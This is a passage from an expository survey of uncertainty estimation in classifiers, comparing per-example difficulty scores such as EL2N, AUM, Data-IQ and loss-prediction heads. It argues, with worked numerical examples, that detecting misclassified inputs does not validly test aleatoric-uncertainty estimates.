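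An ensemble's predictions can also stand in for the unknown η(x). Kotelevskii and Panov treat each member's prediction in turn as the possible truth. Under log loss, the Bayes risk then becomes the members' average entropy, and the excess risk of their average prediction becomes the mutual information. The usual entropy split is therefore the risk identity with the members' predictions substituted for η(x). The choice of substitute matters, because using the average prediction as the truth as well makes the excess risk zero.

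Their experiments with 20-member ensembles suggest that these guesses work only when the true label is one the classifier can predict. When they blurred CIFAR-100 images, which kept their original labels, the excess-risk estimates detected the blurred images better than the Bayes-risk estimates did, with average AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.71. When they gave the same classifiers house numbers, which belong to none of the classes, the Bayes-risk estimates, which are meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, did better, with 0.85 compared with 0.74 for excess risk.

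Repeated measurements give an estimate of noise that does not depend on the model. Biologists run the same assay several times to measure its noise. Lahlou and colleagues suggest training a model on the variance of such repeats and subtracting its output from the predicted error. With K repeats, the average squared deviation from their mean must be multiplied by K/(K − 1), because the mean is calculated from the same outcomes, and this doubles the estimate when there are only two repeats.

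## How is the difficulty of a single prediction measured?

Researchers need a score for how hard each example is before they can attribute that difficulty to the data or to the model. Most of the many proposed scores compare a prediction with the example's recorded label, so they depend partly on which label the annotator happened to choose.

Suppose a network has learned the smudged digit perfectly. It gives "4" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40% throughout training, and so does every other network trained on similar data. The table shows how the smudge scores if its only recorded label is "4" and if its only recorded label is "9". In the formulas, p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label.

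| Measure | Formula | Label "4" | Label "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | −log₂ p | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EL2N | length of the vector p(x) minus the label, coded as 1 and 0 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Margin | logit of the recorded label minus the largest other logit, averaged over training | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Consistency score | share of models trained without the example that predict its label | 1 | 0 |
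| Data-IQ | p(1 − p), averaged over training | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Softmax entropy (bits) | sum of −q log₂ q over the classes, where q is each class's probability | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Loss-prediction head (bits) | learned estimate of the expected log loss | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The image is equally ambiguous in both columns, but the first four measures rate it as harder when the label is "9". (For the margin and the consistency score, lower values mean harder.)

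### Loss and error on held-out data

The most direct measure of an example's difficulty is the loss of a model that did not train on it. Cross-validation gives this loss for every example in a dataset. Researchers split the data into, say, five parts called folds, train a model on four, and record its loss on each example in the fifth. They repeat this until each fold has been held out once, which takes five training runs.

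Cross-validation assumes that the same examples are hard for a model trained on 80% of the data as for a model trained on all of it. This assumption is reasonable for common kinds of input. But if a dataset has only two pangolins and both fall in the same fold, the model that scores them was trained without any pangolins.

When labels are expensive, Lahlou and colleagues avoid setting data aside. They add examples to the training set one by one, and measure the current model's loss on each example before adding it. To get the first losses, they split the initial data at random, train on all but one part, and record the losses on that part.

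EL2N, short for the L2 norm of the error, is the length of the vector of errors in the predicted probabilities. Its square is the Brier score of a single prediction, so the two scores rank examples in the same order. Researchers usually compute EL2N on training examples after a few epochs, or passes through the training data. To measure how much it depends on chance, *Measured or Real?* (2026) trained the same type of network eight times each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with different random seeds, and scored all 50,000 training images after 10 of the 30 epochs. Differences between seeds accounted for 45% of the variance of a single run's scores on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100.

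Averaging eight runs would reduce that share to about 9% and 8%. It would not remove the randomness in the label, because all eight runs use the same label. A smudge labeled "9" would still look harder than an identical smudge labeled "4", and the difference would be more consistent.

### Softmax entropy

Softmax entropy requires one trained model, one forward pass and no label. It assumes that the predicted distribution p(x) is close to the true label distribution η(x), so it fails when the model puts too much probability on one class for an illegible smudge, or spreads probability over several classes for a clear 4.

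Researchers still use softmax entropy as a direct measure of ambiguity. *FOSSIL* (2025), a study of mpox diagnosis with little data, describes an early attempt to quantify "diagnostic ambiguity" with the softmax entropy of a pretrained network, to sort 102 mpox-positive images into stages of increasing difficulty for training. The entropies varied too much between folds to give stable thresholds, and *FOSSIL* switched to a different softmax-based score. With so few images, chance differences between the folds may explain much of the variation. Even so, an entropy high enough to mark an image as ambiguous in one sample may be ordinary in another.

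### Margins during training

Geoff Pleiss and colleagues introduced the area under the margin, or AUM, in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020). The margin is positive when the network predicts the recorded label and negative when it predicts another class. AUM is the average margin over all epochs, so it needs only the logits from one ordinary training run.

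The method assumes that a mislabelled example tends to have a smaller margin than a correctly labelled one at any point in training. Suppose an annotator recorded a clear 4 as a 9. The many correctly labelled 4s train the network to predict "4" for similar images, so the example's margins over four epochs might be −3, −5, −2 and 2. By the last epoch the network has learned the wrong label, but the average margin is still −2. A correctly labelled 4 with margins of 1, 4, 6 and 9 has an average of 5.

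To choose a cutoff for AUM, Pleiss and colleagues add fake examples during training that behave like mislabelled ones. They then flag real examples whose AUM is similar or lower.

AUM is better for finding wrong labels than for finding ambiguous inputs. The smudge has a margin of 0.41 or −0.41, which puts it between clear examples with the right label and clear examples with the wrong one. Ranking by AUM would therefore place the most ambiguous images well below the top of the list. A correctly labelled bat that the network mistakes for a bird can also have margins as negative as a mislabelled bird's.

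### Consistency across training sets

Ziheng Jiang and colleagues measure difficulty by how much data a model needs before it gets an example right. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2020) defines an example's consistency profile as the chance, at each training-set size, that a model trained on a subset of the data without that example predicts its label correctly. The consistency score, or C-score, condenses the profile into one number.

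The method scores each example using only models that did not train on it, but it needs many training runs. Jiang and colleagues developed a procedure for estimating the score and applied it to MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The profile can help separate noise from a lack of data, but averaging it into a single number loses this information. Suppose models trained on small, medium and large subsets recognise an unusual way of writing a 4 in 10%, 50% and 90% of cases. For a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, they might predict the recorded label in 50% of cases at every subset size. Both examples average 50%, but more data helps only with the unusual 4.

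Counting right and wrong predictions also hides noise when one class is slightly more likely. Given enough data, nearly every model will classify the 60/40 smudge as a 4. The C-score will then be close to 1 if the annotator wrote "4" and close to 0 if the annotator wrote "9", and neither value reflects the 40% Bayes error.

### Heads that predict loss or correctness

A network can also learn to estimate its own error on each input. Mucsányi and colleagues benchmarked two versions of this approach. A loss-prediction head is a small extra network that estimates the loss of the main network's prediction. A correctness-prediction head estimates the probability that the predicted class is right. Both need labels only during training.

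Like DEUP's error predictor, a loss-prediction head trained with squared error converges on the pointwise risk. For the overconfident model that predicts 90/10 for the 60/40 smudge, that risk is 1.42 bits. If the head outputs a number c, its average squared error is

(c − 1.42)² + 2.41

The head cannot change the variance of the loss, 2.41, so its best output is 1.42 bits. This figure is the sum of the noise and the model's own error, and more training examples would only make the head's estimate of that sum more precise.

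A correctness-prediction head trained with log loss or squared error converges to the η of the predicted class. For the smudge, this is 0.6, even if the main network is very overconfident. But if the network classifies a clear image of a bat as a bird, the ideal head outputs a 0% chance that the prediction is correct, even though the label has no noise.

A loss predictor can be exactly right without any information about the label. When a two-class model predicts 50/50, its log loss is 1 bit whichever label occurs, so a loss predictor that outputs 1 bit is correct for both a fair coin toss and a clear image of a 4. Gollakota and colleagues call such predictions blind spots.

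A loss predictor can beat the main model's own estimate of its loss only where that model is miscalibrated, so a loss head should add little after successful training. Experiments by Gollakota and colleagues on credit defaults and bank marketing fit this. Loss predictors had a clear advantage when the main model was a decision tree, a support vector machine or naive Bayes, all of which were poorly calibrated, but almost none when it was logistic regression, a random forest or a neural network. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) extends the theory to 0-1 loss, and so to predicting whether a classification is correct.

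The exception is a loss head with information that the main model lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on X-rays, in a hospital that also has doctors' observations and patients' histories. With this extra information, a loss head may be able to predict some errors that were pure noise given the X-ray alone. A loss head that beats the main model's own estimate can therefore be a sign of missing features as well as poor learning.

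Loss predictors can also use how a model's predictions change during training. *Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) does this for boosting, which builds a model in rounds. It summarises how the prediction for each example moves from round to round, for instance how widely it varies and how often it changes sign. A second model then learns from these features to predict the squared error on held-out examples. Because the score still estimates expected loss, it also mixes noise with model error.

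### Data-IQ and Data Maps

Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, go further and call a score based on training dynamics "aleatoric uncertainty". They developed it mainly for tabular medical data, in which patients with similar features may have different outcomes. The method saves several checkpoints during training, computes p for each training example at each checkpoint, and averages p(1 − p) across the checkpoints. It works with any model that trains in stages, including boosted trees.

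An older method, Data Maps, uses the same record. Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced it in *Dataset Cartography* (2020) to map a dataset by how a model learns it. Each example has a confidence, which is the mean of p over the epochs, and a variability, which measures how much p changes across them. Seedat and colleagues express variability as the variance of p and interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

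For example, suppose p is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at four checkpoints. The values of p(1 − p) are 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, so the Data-IQ score, which is their mean, is 0.20. The mean of p is 0.5, and the squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, so the variance is 0.05. The score and the variance add up to 0.25, the variance of a fair coin flip (counted as 0 or 1).

This is the variance split for ensembles, with checkpoints in place of members. All the members of an ensemble have finished training, but early checkpoints come from a model that has learned very little, so the Data-IQ score partly reflects how long the model took to learn the example. If p for a clear 4 is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 at four successive checkpoints, its score is 0.11, even though its label has no noise.

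Seedat and colleagues object that variability misses ambiguous examples. If p, the probability the model assigns to the labelled class, stays at 0.5 throughout training, its variance is zero, so Data Maps does not count the example as ambiguous. Data-IQ gives it 0.25, the highest possible score. The objection is sound, but Data-IQ would also give 0.25 to a clearly written 4 if p stayed at 0.5 throughout training.

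### A score that does not rise with difficulty

An example whose p stays at 0.05 is very hard, with a log loss of 4.32 bits. But its Data-IQ score is only 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, the same as that of an easy example at p = 0.95. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and falls on either side, so plotting it against mean p produces an arch, which Seedat and colleagues observed on every dataset. They show that the arch follows from the formula when p stays close to its mean, so its appearance is not evidence about the data.

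The symmetry of p(1 − p) is partly an advantage in a measure of noise. With two classes, its value does not depend on which label happened to be observed. If p equals the true probability η, it also equals η(1 − η), the variance of the label. Gollakota and colleagues use the same formula for a two-class model's own estimate of its squared error. Data-IQ averages that estimate over training and, like softmax entropy, is only as accurate as the model's probabilities.

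With more than two classes, the score depends on the recorded label again. The scrawl, for example, has a 65% chance of being a 4 and a 5% chance of being each of seven other digits. Even if the model knows these probabilities exactly, the scrawl scores 0.23 when the annotator wrote "4" and 0.0475 when the annotator wrote one of those seven digits.

The score is equally low when mean p is near 0 and when it is near 1, so Data-IQ also uses mean p to sort examples into three groups. By default, an example whose score is below the dataset's median is Easy if its mean p is at least 0.75 and Hard if its mean p is at most 0.25. All other examples are Ambiguous. This rule makes at least half of any dataset Ambiguous, however clean its labels are. Users can change the score cut-off, and Seedat and colleagues presumably did so in one experiment, because they report that up to 70% of the examples were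 Easy.

In the medical data, the Hard group consists of severely ill patients who survived and less severely ill patients who died. Seedat and colleagues attribute these outcomes to randomness. Suppose that 95% of patients with a certain record die, and that the model predicts this probability correctly. The patients who die are then Easy and the few who survive are Hard, although η(x) is the same for all of them. The score correctly gives both groups the same low noise. As one would expect, Seedat and colleagues could not reliably tell Easy from Hard patients by their features, so for new patients the method identifies only the Ambiguous ones.

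*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024), a later benchmark, compares 13 difficulty measures on deliberately mislabelled or altered examples. For both Data-IQ and Data Maps, it scores hard examples by confidence and uses the uncertainty terms only to set ambiguous examples apart. Its results for Data-IQ are therefore little evidence of how well p(1 − p) measures noise. According to the paper, none of these methods can determine which type of hardness a dataset contains.

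### What Data-IQ's experiments support

The strongest result in the Data-IQ paper is that Data-IQ ranks examples similarly when the type of model changes, while Data Maps often ranks them quite differently. Seedat and colleagues trained a neural network and three types of boosted trees to similar accuracy on four medical prediction tasks, then compared how the models ranked the same patients. The average rank correlation between models was 0.72 to 0.85 for Data-IQ and 0.44 to 0.53 for Data Maps. This agreement does not establish that the Data-IQ score measures noise, because models that learn from the same records can share the same mistakes.

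Another experiment added patient features one at a time, starting with those least correlated with the outcome. The Ambiguous group shrank and the Easy group grew as the more informative features were added. Aleatoric uncertainty should fall when a model receives better measurements, but total uncertainty would usually fall too, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

The share of Ambiguous examples rose as the dataset grew, which is harder to reconcile with the name "aleatoric". Seedat and colleagues explain that a larger dataset contains more patients with similar features and different outcomes. But a patient's η(x) does not depend on how many other patients are in the dataset. With few patients, a model may fit each outcome confidently because no similar patient had a different one. The score then misses noise that was already present, so it depends on how easily the model can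 fit its training labels.

The groups were still useful. When Seedat and colleagues trained a model on American prostate-cancer records and tested it on British ones, or the reverse, accuracy rose steadily as they removed Ambiguous examples from the training data. In a test on film reviews, the Ambiguous ones often mixed praise with criticism and averaged 283 words, compared with 163 for Easy reviews. Some of the Hard reviews were enthusiastic but labelled negative, which suggests the labels were wrong. The groups seem sensible in these examples, but Seedat and colleagues did not compare the scores with known label distributions in any of the experiments.

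### Memorisation

Difficulty scores computed on training examples become less informative as training continues, because a large network can eventually fit labels that follow no pattern. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers could learn random labels for CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Such a network can also reduce its loss to nearly zero on every mislabelled or ambiguous training image.

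Early in training, the network mostly learns patterns that many examples share, and the correctly labelled 4s outweigh the occasional 4 recorded as a 9. Once the network has fitted the common examples, their losses are small and hardly affect its weights. The remaining errors then dominate the training signal, and the network learns the exceptions one by one.

After training, most training examples look equally easy. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) reports a trained network's confidence p in the recorded label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. p was at least 0.95 for 76% of the images, with a large spike near 1, so it could hardly rank the images in that majority. Many of them are easy, but any noisy examples the network had memorised would be hidden among them.

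Averaging over training delays the effect of memorisation but does not remove it. Suppose p for an ambiguous example is 0.4 for ten epochs, after which the network memorises the label and p stays at 0.99. The Data-IQ score is 0.24 after ten epochs but only 0.03 after a hundred. Seedat and colleagues found that their score hardly changed when they trained beyond their usual stopping point of about ten epochs. However, they used small models on tabular data, and the result may not hold for a large network that fits every label.

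One way to limit the effect of memorisation is to compute the scores early in training, as *Measured or Real?* does with EL2N at epoch 10. But at that stage the network has not yet learned rare patterns either, so a clear image of a pangolin may score as hard as a mislabelled image of a bird. Scoring held-out data avoids memorisation without stopping early, but it requires extra training runs or leaves fewer examples for training.

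The same caution applies to heads that predict loss or correctness. If the main network has memorised its training set, its losses there are almost zero, and a head trained on the same examples learns to predict almost no loss. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, neither type of head needed a validation set for training, which saves data but means that the heads learn from examples the main network has already fitted.

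### Combined scores and data augmentation

Recent work often combines several difficulty measures. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which examines why image networks fail on scientific data, averages seven or more, including AUM, EL2N, how often the network forgets an example it had learned, and prediction depth, which depends on the layer at which an example's class becomes clear. The average is meant to cover mislabelled, ill-posed and atypical examples together. It may find more of the hard examples than any single measure, but a high value does not indicate why an example is hard.

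Arigbabu and Arigbabu (2026), in *Difficulty-Aware Sample Allocation for Adaptive Data Augmentation in Semantic Segmentation*, use a combined score to decide how to train. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, for example with rotations or changed colours, and their method alters the difficult images more strongly. The difficulty score is a weighted sum:

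- 35% is "prediction ambiguity", the entropy of the average prediction over several dropout passes.
- 35% is the current training loss.
- 20% reflects how rare the image's classes are.
- 10% reflects how much of the image lies on the boundaries between objects.

The entropy of the prediction averaged over dropout passes is the total uncertainty in the usual split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It also rises when the passes give different predictions, so the name "ambiguity" is misleading. Arigbabu and Arigbabu themselves write that this signal captures model uncertainty.

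On a set of pet photographs, the method raised one network's mean intersection over union (a measure of the overlap between predicted and true regions) from 0.633 to 0.740. This is good evidence that difficulty can guide augmentation, but it does not show that the entropy measures ambiguity. The single-signal comparisons tested loss, rarity and boundaries but not entropy, so they do not show how much the entropy contributes. Extra variations of an image also help most when the network can still learn from it, which is a reason to augment images with high epistemic uncertainty rather than truly ambiguous ones.

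## Does detecting misclassified inputs test an aleatoric estimate?

The idea that hard inputs are noisy also affects how researchers test aleatoric estimates. They can rarely compare an estimate with the true label distribution, so many use misclassification detection, which needs only an ordinary labelled test set. An aleatoric score does well on this test if it is higher for the inputs the classifier gets wrong than for those it gets right. Epistemic scores are tested with out-of-distribution detection, where the score should be higher for unfamiliar inputs, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

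The first test, detecting misclassified inputs, is valid for aleatoric uncertainty only if a classifier's errors indicate noisy labels. Otherwise, doing well on both tests doesn't show that a method has separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

### How the two tests became a pair

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, tested both an aleatoric and an epistemic score on detecting errors and on detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Their evidential method computes the aleatoric score from the highest class probability in the average prediction, and the epistemic score from the Dirichlet parameters. With their larger network on CIFAR-10, the aleatoric score was slightly better at detecting errors (97.8 against 97.3, out of 100) and also better at detecting house numbers (80.2 against 77.7). On one tabular dataset, however, the epistemic score was much better at detecting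 classes left out of training (88.7 against 72.9).

In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) judged aleatoric scores by their correlation with prediction error on familiar data, and epistemic scores by their behaviour on altered and unfamiliar data. They warned that out-of-distribution detection alone is not enough to test an epistemic score, because a model may still perform well on some unfamiliar inputs. They gave no similar warning about aleatoric scores, although they attributed errors on familiar data to the choice of training data, model and parameters as well as to noise.

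Researchers use similar scores for graph neural networks, which can classify the members of a social network from their features and connections. In *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) treat the entropy of the prediction as aleatoric uncertainty. Their epistemic score rises with distance from the training data, and they evaluate it by how well it detects unfamiliar nodes.

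Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) use the paired tests in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, explaining that a higher aleatoric score means the predicted class is more likely to be wrong. This is true of any useful measure of total uncertainty, so it doesn't justify reserving the misclassification test for aleatoric scores.

Their method also shows that the test may reveal little about a new technique. It adds a small network to a trained classifier to estimate the total evidence for a prediction, then multiplies the classifier's probabilities by an amount based on that evidence to get Dirichlet parameters. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the multiplier is 20, the parameters are 18 and 2. The aleatoric score is computed from the parameters divided by their sum, which gives 0.9 and 0.1 again. Unless the method also spreads evidence between neighbouring nodes, the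 added network doesn't affect this score, so the error-detection test evaluates only the original classifier's confidence.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, follow the paired protocol in full. Their method, MoDEX, has one "advocate" for each class, whose opinion is a Dirichlet distribution, and the network weights these opinions to make a prediction. They use the aleatoric score to detect errors because it reflects ambiguity in the final prediction, and the epistemic score to detect unfamiliar inputs because it captures the model's own uncertainty.

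MoDEX did best in the main comparisons, which included several evidential methods and dropout. On CIFAR-100 it scored 96.2 out of 100 for detecting errors, compared with 94.0 for the runner-up and 91.3 for a standard evidential network. These figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, with correct predictions as the positive cases, so a random uncertainty score would get about the classifier's accuracy, which is 76 for MoDEX and 46 for the standard evidential network. The comparison therefore reflects both the quality of the uncertainty score and the accuracy of the classifier.

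### Many "aleatoric" scores measure total uncertainty

*Posterior Network*, MoDEX, and the graph method of Yu and colleagues all compute their aleatoric score from the average prediction. But in the usual entropy split, the average prediction gives the total uncertainty, not the aleatoric part.

The difference matters most when the model has little evidence. MoDEX's formula would give an aleatoric score of 1 bit both to the Dirichlet parameters (1, 1), which represent no evidence about the class probabilities, and to (50, 50), which represent strong evidence that both probabilities are close to 0.5. Its epistemic score, the total variance of the class probabilities, does distinguish them, at 0.167 for the first and 0.005 for the second.

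Yoon and Kim accurately describe their aleatoric score as the ambiguity left after all the opinions have been combined. But that ambiguity includes whatever the model has failed to learn. Their error-detection results are good evidence that MoDEX's total uncertainty is useful, but they provide little evidence about whether MoDEX can isolate noise.

### A perfect aleatoric score can do badly

Suppose a classifier receives three kinds of input:

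- 45% are clear, and it always classifies them correctly.
- 45% are ambiguous, with a 60/40 label distribution. It picks the more likely class and is wrong 40% of the time.
- 10% are clear but were rare in training, and it always gets them wrong.

On average, the model misclassifies 28 of every 100 inputs, of which 18 are ambiguous and 10 are rare. Of the 72 it classifies correctly, 45 are clear and 27 are ambiguous.

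A perfect aleatoric score is 0.4 for the ambiguous inputs and 0 for all the others. If we draw one misclassified input and one correctly classified input at random, the misclassified one scores higher in 40% of pairs, ties in 46%, and scores lower in 13%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.63.

The table compares this score with a perfect epistemic score, which is the excess risk, and with the true probability of an error, which is the sum of these two scores. The last column uses a more direct test of aleatoric scores, in which the positive cases are inputs with more than one possible label, whether or not the classifier gets them right. Mucsányi and colleagues describe this test in their textbook as much less popular.

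| Score | Clear | Ambiguous | Rare | AUROC for errors | AUROC for ambiguous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True aleatoric uncertainty | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |
| True epistemic uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| True error probability | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The perfect aleatoric score ranks last at detecting errors but first at detecting ambiguity. As in the total uncertainty trap, choosing a method by how well it detects errors would favor one that reported the error probability as "aleatoric uncertainty", even though that method would give its highest scores to inputs with no noise.

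Without the rare inputs, the test works as intended. If clear and ambiguous inputs are equally common, the error probability equals the aleatoric uncertainty, so no score can do better than a perfect aleatoric one. But even the perfect score has an AUROC of only 0.81, because the classifier gets 80 of every 100 inputs right, and 30 of those are ambiguous inputs with the same score as the errors. If every input had a 60/40 label distribution, a perfect aleatoric score would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the highest value possible on that dataset.

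Rare inputs are a practical problem too. In one experiment, Yoon and Kim trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the rarest class had 1% as many images as the most common one. MoDEX's error rate rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. Removing ships from a training set does not make a photograph of a ship less clear. If the test photographs were as clear as before, the change in training data caused about three quarters of the errors. An aleatoric score that flagged those errors would detect misclassified inputs better by responding to epistemic uncertainty.

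### What the best possible score would measure

The result in the worked example holds generally. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2025) proves that, for two-class tasks, a score has the highest possible AUROC for error detection if and only if it ranks inputs by the classifier's true probability of error. This is useful because these probabilities can't be observed in an ordinary test set, but AUROC can still test the ranking, since the randomness in individual labels averages out over many pairs of inputs.

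Pignet and colleagues treat the Bayes error as aleatoric uncertainty, but a real classifier's error probability can also include excess risk. The test can therefore rank aleatoric scores fairly only if excess risk does not change the order of the inputs, which is the same condition that difficulty must meet as a proxy.

To test the theory, they compared each score's AUROC with how well the score's ranking agreed with the true error probabilities. On artificial data with known probabilities, the correlation between AUROC and agreement was 0.95. On real data, they estimated the probabilities from several annotators' labels. The correlation was above 0.99 for 116 image models on ImageNet, 0.83 for 70 language models classifying texts as positive or negative, and 0.65 for the image models on CIFAR-10. The AUROC is therefore usually a good guide to which score best predicts errors, but a much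 weaker one on CIFAR-10.

Pignet and colleagues propose a second metric, which replaces whether a prediction is right or wrong with 1 minus the model's probability for the recorded label. The score that does best on this metric is 1 minus the model's probability for the class that is truly most likely. It is meant to find inputs on which the model favours the wrong class, even if the recorded label happens to match the prediction.

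This metric doesn't isolate noise either. Suppose a model predicts 99/1 for the smudged digit, whose label distribution is 60/40, and 50/50 for a clear 4. The best score under the second metric would be 0.01 for the smudge and 0.5 for the clear 4, even though the smudge is noisier. Neither metric needs a known truth, because both measure how far to trust a particular model, and a model can be unreliable on inputs that have no noise.

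### Can the better error detector reveal the main source of uncertainty?

Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, take the inference a step further. They use misclassification detection to decide which kind of uncertainty dominates in a dataset. CUPID is a small module that they insert into a trained network without changing the network's weights. It produces two scores:

- The aleatoric score is a learned variance, trained with a version of Kendall and Gal's loss.
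- For the epistemic score, the module learns to change the network's internal features as much as possible while leaving its prediction the same. The score is how much the prediction changes anyway.

On eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, the aleatoric score identified errors with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.769 for the epistemic score. On photographs of skin lesions, the epistemic score did better, with 0.855 compared with 0.769 for the aleatoric score. In each case the better score also beat all the other methods Xu and Fan tested. They infer that noise is the main source of uncertainty in the glaucoma model, while epistemic uncertainty matters more for skin lesions.

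The inference can fail even with perfect scores. In the worked example, noise causes 18 of the 28 errors, yet the perfect epistemic score detects errors better than the perfect aleatoric score (AUROC 0.68 vs. 0.63). This is because the ambiguous inputs also include 27 correct predictions, which get the same high aleatoric score as the errors. The epistemic score misses more errors but doesn't flag any correct predictions.

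CUPID's scores are also far from pure measures of the two uncertainties. As in Kendall and Gal's method, both noise and patterns that the network has failed to learn can raise the variance. A score trained on the size of errors unsurprisingly detects errors well.

The epistemic score has the opposite problem, because softmax probabilities are most sensitive to changes in the logits near 50/50. Adding 0.1 to the difference between two logits moves a 50/50 prediction by 2.5 percentage points, but a 99/1 prediction by only about 0.1 percentage points. An ambiguous image may therefore get a high epistemic score even if the network has learned its label distribution exactly.

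*Posterior Network*, another method in the same comparison, leads to a different conclusion. Its aleatoric score detected errors better than its epistemic score on both datasets, with 0.671 against 0.559 for glaucoma and 0.793 against 0.751 for skin lesions. By the same reasoning, noise would be the main source in both. The two methods use differently trained networks, so their epistemic uncertainties may really differ, but a conclusion about the images should not depend on the choice of method.

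The out-of-distribution results are also evidence against treating CUPID's two scores as literal measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When Xu and Fan showed the glaucoma model CIFAR-10 photographs, the aleatoric score detected them better than the epistemic score, with an AUROC of 0.983 against 0.898. They explain that the aleatoric score is high where inputs are both unpredictable and poorly represented in the training data. They may well be right, but a score that rises when inputs are poorly represented is partly epistemic. On another set of glaucoma images, the aleatoric score did worse than chance, at 0.379, while the epistemic score reached 0.877.

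Other methods have similar trouble with this half of the protocol. De Jong and colleagues excluded out-of-distribution detection from their combined disentanglement score because the aleatoric and epistemic estimates behaved so similarly on it.

A hospital could still use Xu and Fan's results to choose the score that best detects errors on its own images. To find out whether noise causes those errors, it would need other evidence, such as independent second opinions on the misclassified images or a test of whether more training data removes the errors.

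### Evidential networks and misclassified classes

Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) also treat errors as a sign of noise. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, they argue that an evidential network's supposedly epistemic score correlates with misclassification and therefore includes aleatoric uncertainty.

They trace the problem to the network's regulariser, which penalises evidence for wrong classes. Suppose the training data contains many smudges that annotators label sometimes as 4 and sometimes as 9. The regulariser penalises evidence for "4" whenever the label is "9", and vice versa, so the network learns to produce little evidence for either class. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is then high, even if it has been trained on thousands of similar smudges and more data would not help.

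To test this, Davies and colleagues trained 90 small networks on MNIST digits and compared the uncertainty for each digit with its recall, the share of its test images that the network recognised. For the evidential networks, the correlation was −0.9975, so uncertainty was highest for the digits recognised least often. Two related methods that train with out-of-distribution examples had much weaker correlations, −0.49 and −0.40. The rank correlation for the evidential networks was weaker too, at −0.85, so a few cases with very low recall may account for part of the nearly perfect linear correlation.

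The uncertainty score also contained information about an input's class. Davies and colleagues used simple classifiers to predict whether a film review was positive or negative from this score alone. The best was right 94.3% of the time, about the same as the evidential network itself (94.0%). When the score came from a related method that trains on out-of-distribution examples, accuracy was only 55%, close to guessing. On MNIST, the best simple classifier reached 38%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits and 98% for the network.

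These results are strong evidence that the score is a flawed measure of the model's epistemic uncertainty about an individual input. It takes one value for nearly all positive reviews and another for nearly all negative ones, so it is of little use for identifying which reviews are unfamiliar.

These results are weaker evidence that the score measures noise. Davies and colleagues regard misclassification as a property of the dataset, and so as aleatoric. But all 90 networks learned from the same digits, and they differed in random seed and in how quickly the regulariser took effect. If one network recognises fewer 9s than another, the difference comes from training, not from noise in the images, and a good epistemic score should rise. The regulariser explanation is plausible, but testing it would require separating ambiguous 9s from those the network has failed to learn.

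### When error detection is the right test

Misclassification detection is the right test when the aim is to abstain from wrong predictions, whatever their cause. In selective prediction, a classifier handles the inputs on which it is most reliable and passes the rest to a person or another system. An error on a rare input does as much harm as an equally serious error on an ambiguous one, so the score used to reject inputs should include both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) concludes from both theory and experiments that it is best to reject inputs by total uncertainty.

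In the worked example, suppose a person can check 45 of every 100 inputs. Ranking by the true error probability sends the person all 10 rare inputs and 35 of the ambiguous ones. The classifier answers the remaining 55 and makes about four errors, an error rate of 7%. Ranking by perfect aleatoric uncertainty sends the person all 45 ambiguous inputs and leaves the classifier the 10 rare ones, so the error rate is 18%. Ranking by perfect epistemic uncertainty sends the person the 10 rare inputs and 35 of the others at random, which leaves an error rate of about 20%.

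Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, find that the measure of total uncertainty used for selective prediction should also ideally be based on the same loss as the task. For example, if all errors count equally, a classifier with perfect probabilities should reject the 60/40 smudge before the scrawl with a 65% chance of being a 4, even though the scrawl has higher entropy.

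In their experiments, the best measure depended on the task. Mutual information did best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Epistemic uncertainty based on 0-1 loss did best for active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next.

A classifier in use may need to abstain on unfamiliar inputs and also on familiar ones it is likely to get wrong. Evaluating these two tasks separately can then be misleading. The usual out-of-distribution test counts it as a mistake to flag any familiar input, even one the classifier gets wrong. If an uncertainty score for a digit classifier flags both a shoe and a misclassified digit, the test penalizes it for the digit, although abstaining would have been right in both cases. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared the usual test with a version that leaves out the misclassified familiar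 inputs. The ranking of the uncertainty scores changed considerably in many of its experiments.

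## When does difficulty give the wrong answer about noise?

Prediction difficulty is a good proxy for noise when hard inputs are noisy and easy inputs are not. The table shows these two cases and the two where the proxy fails.

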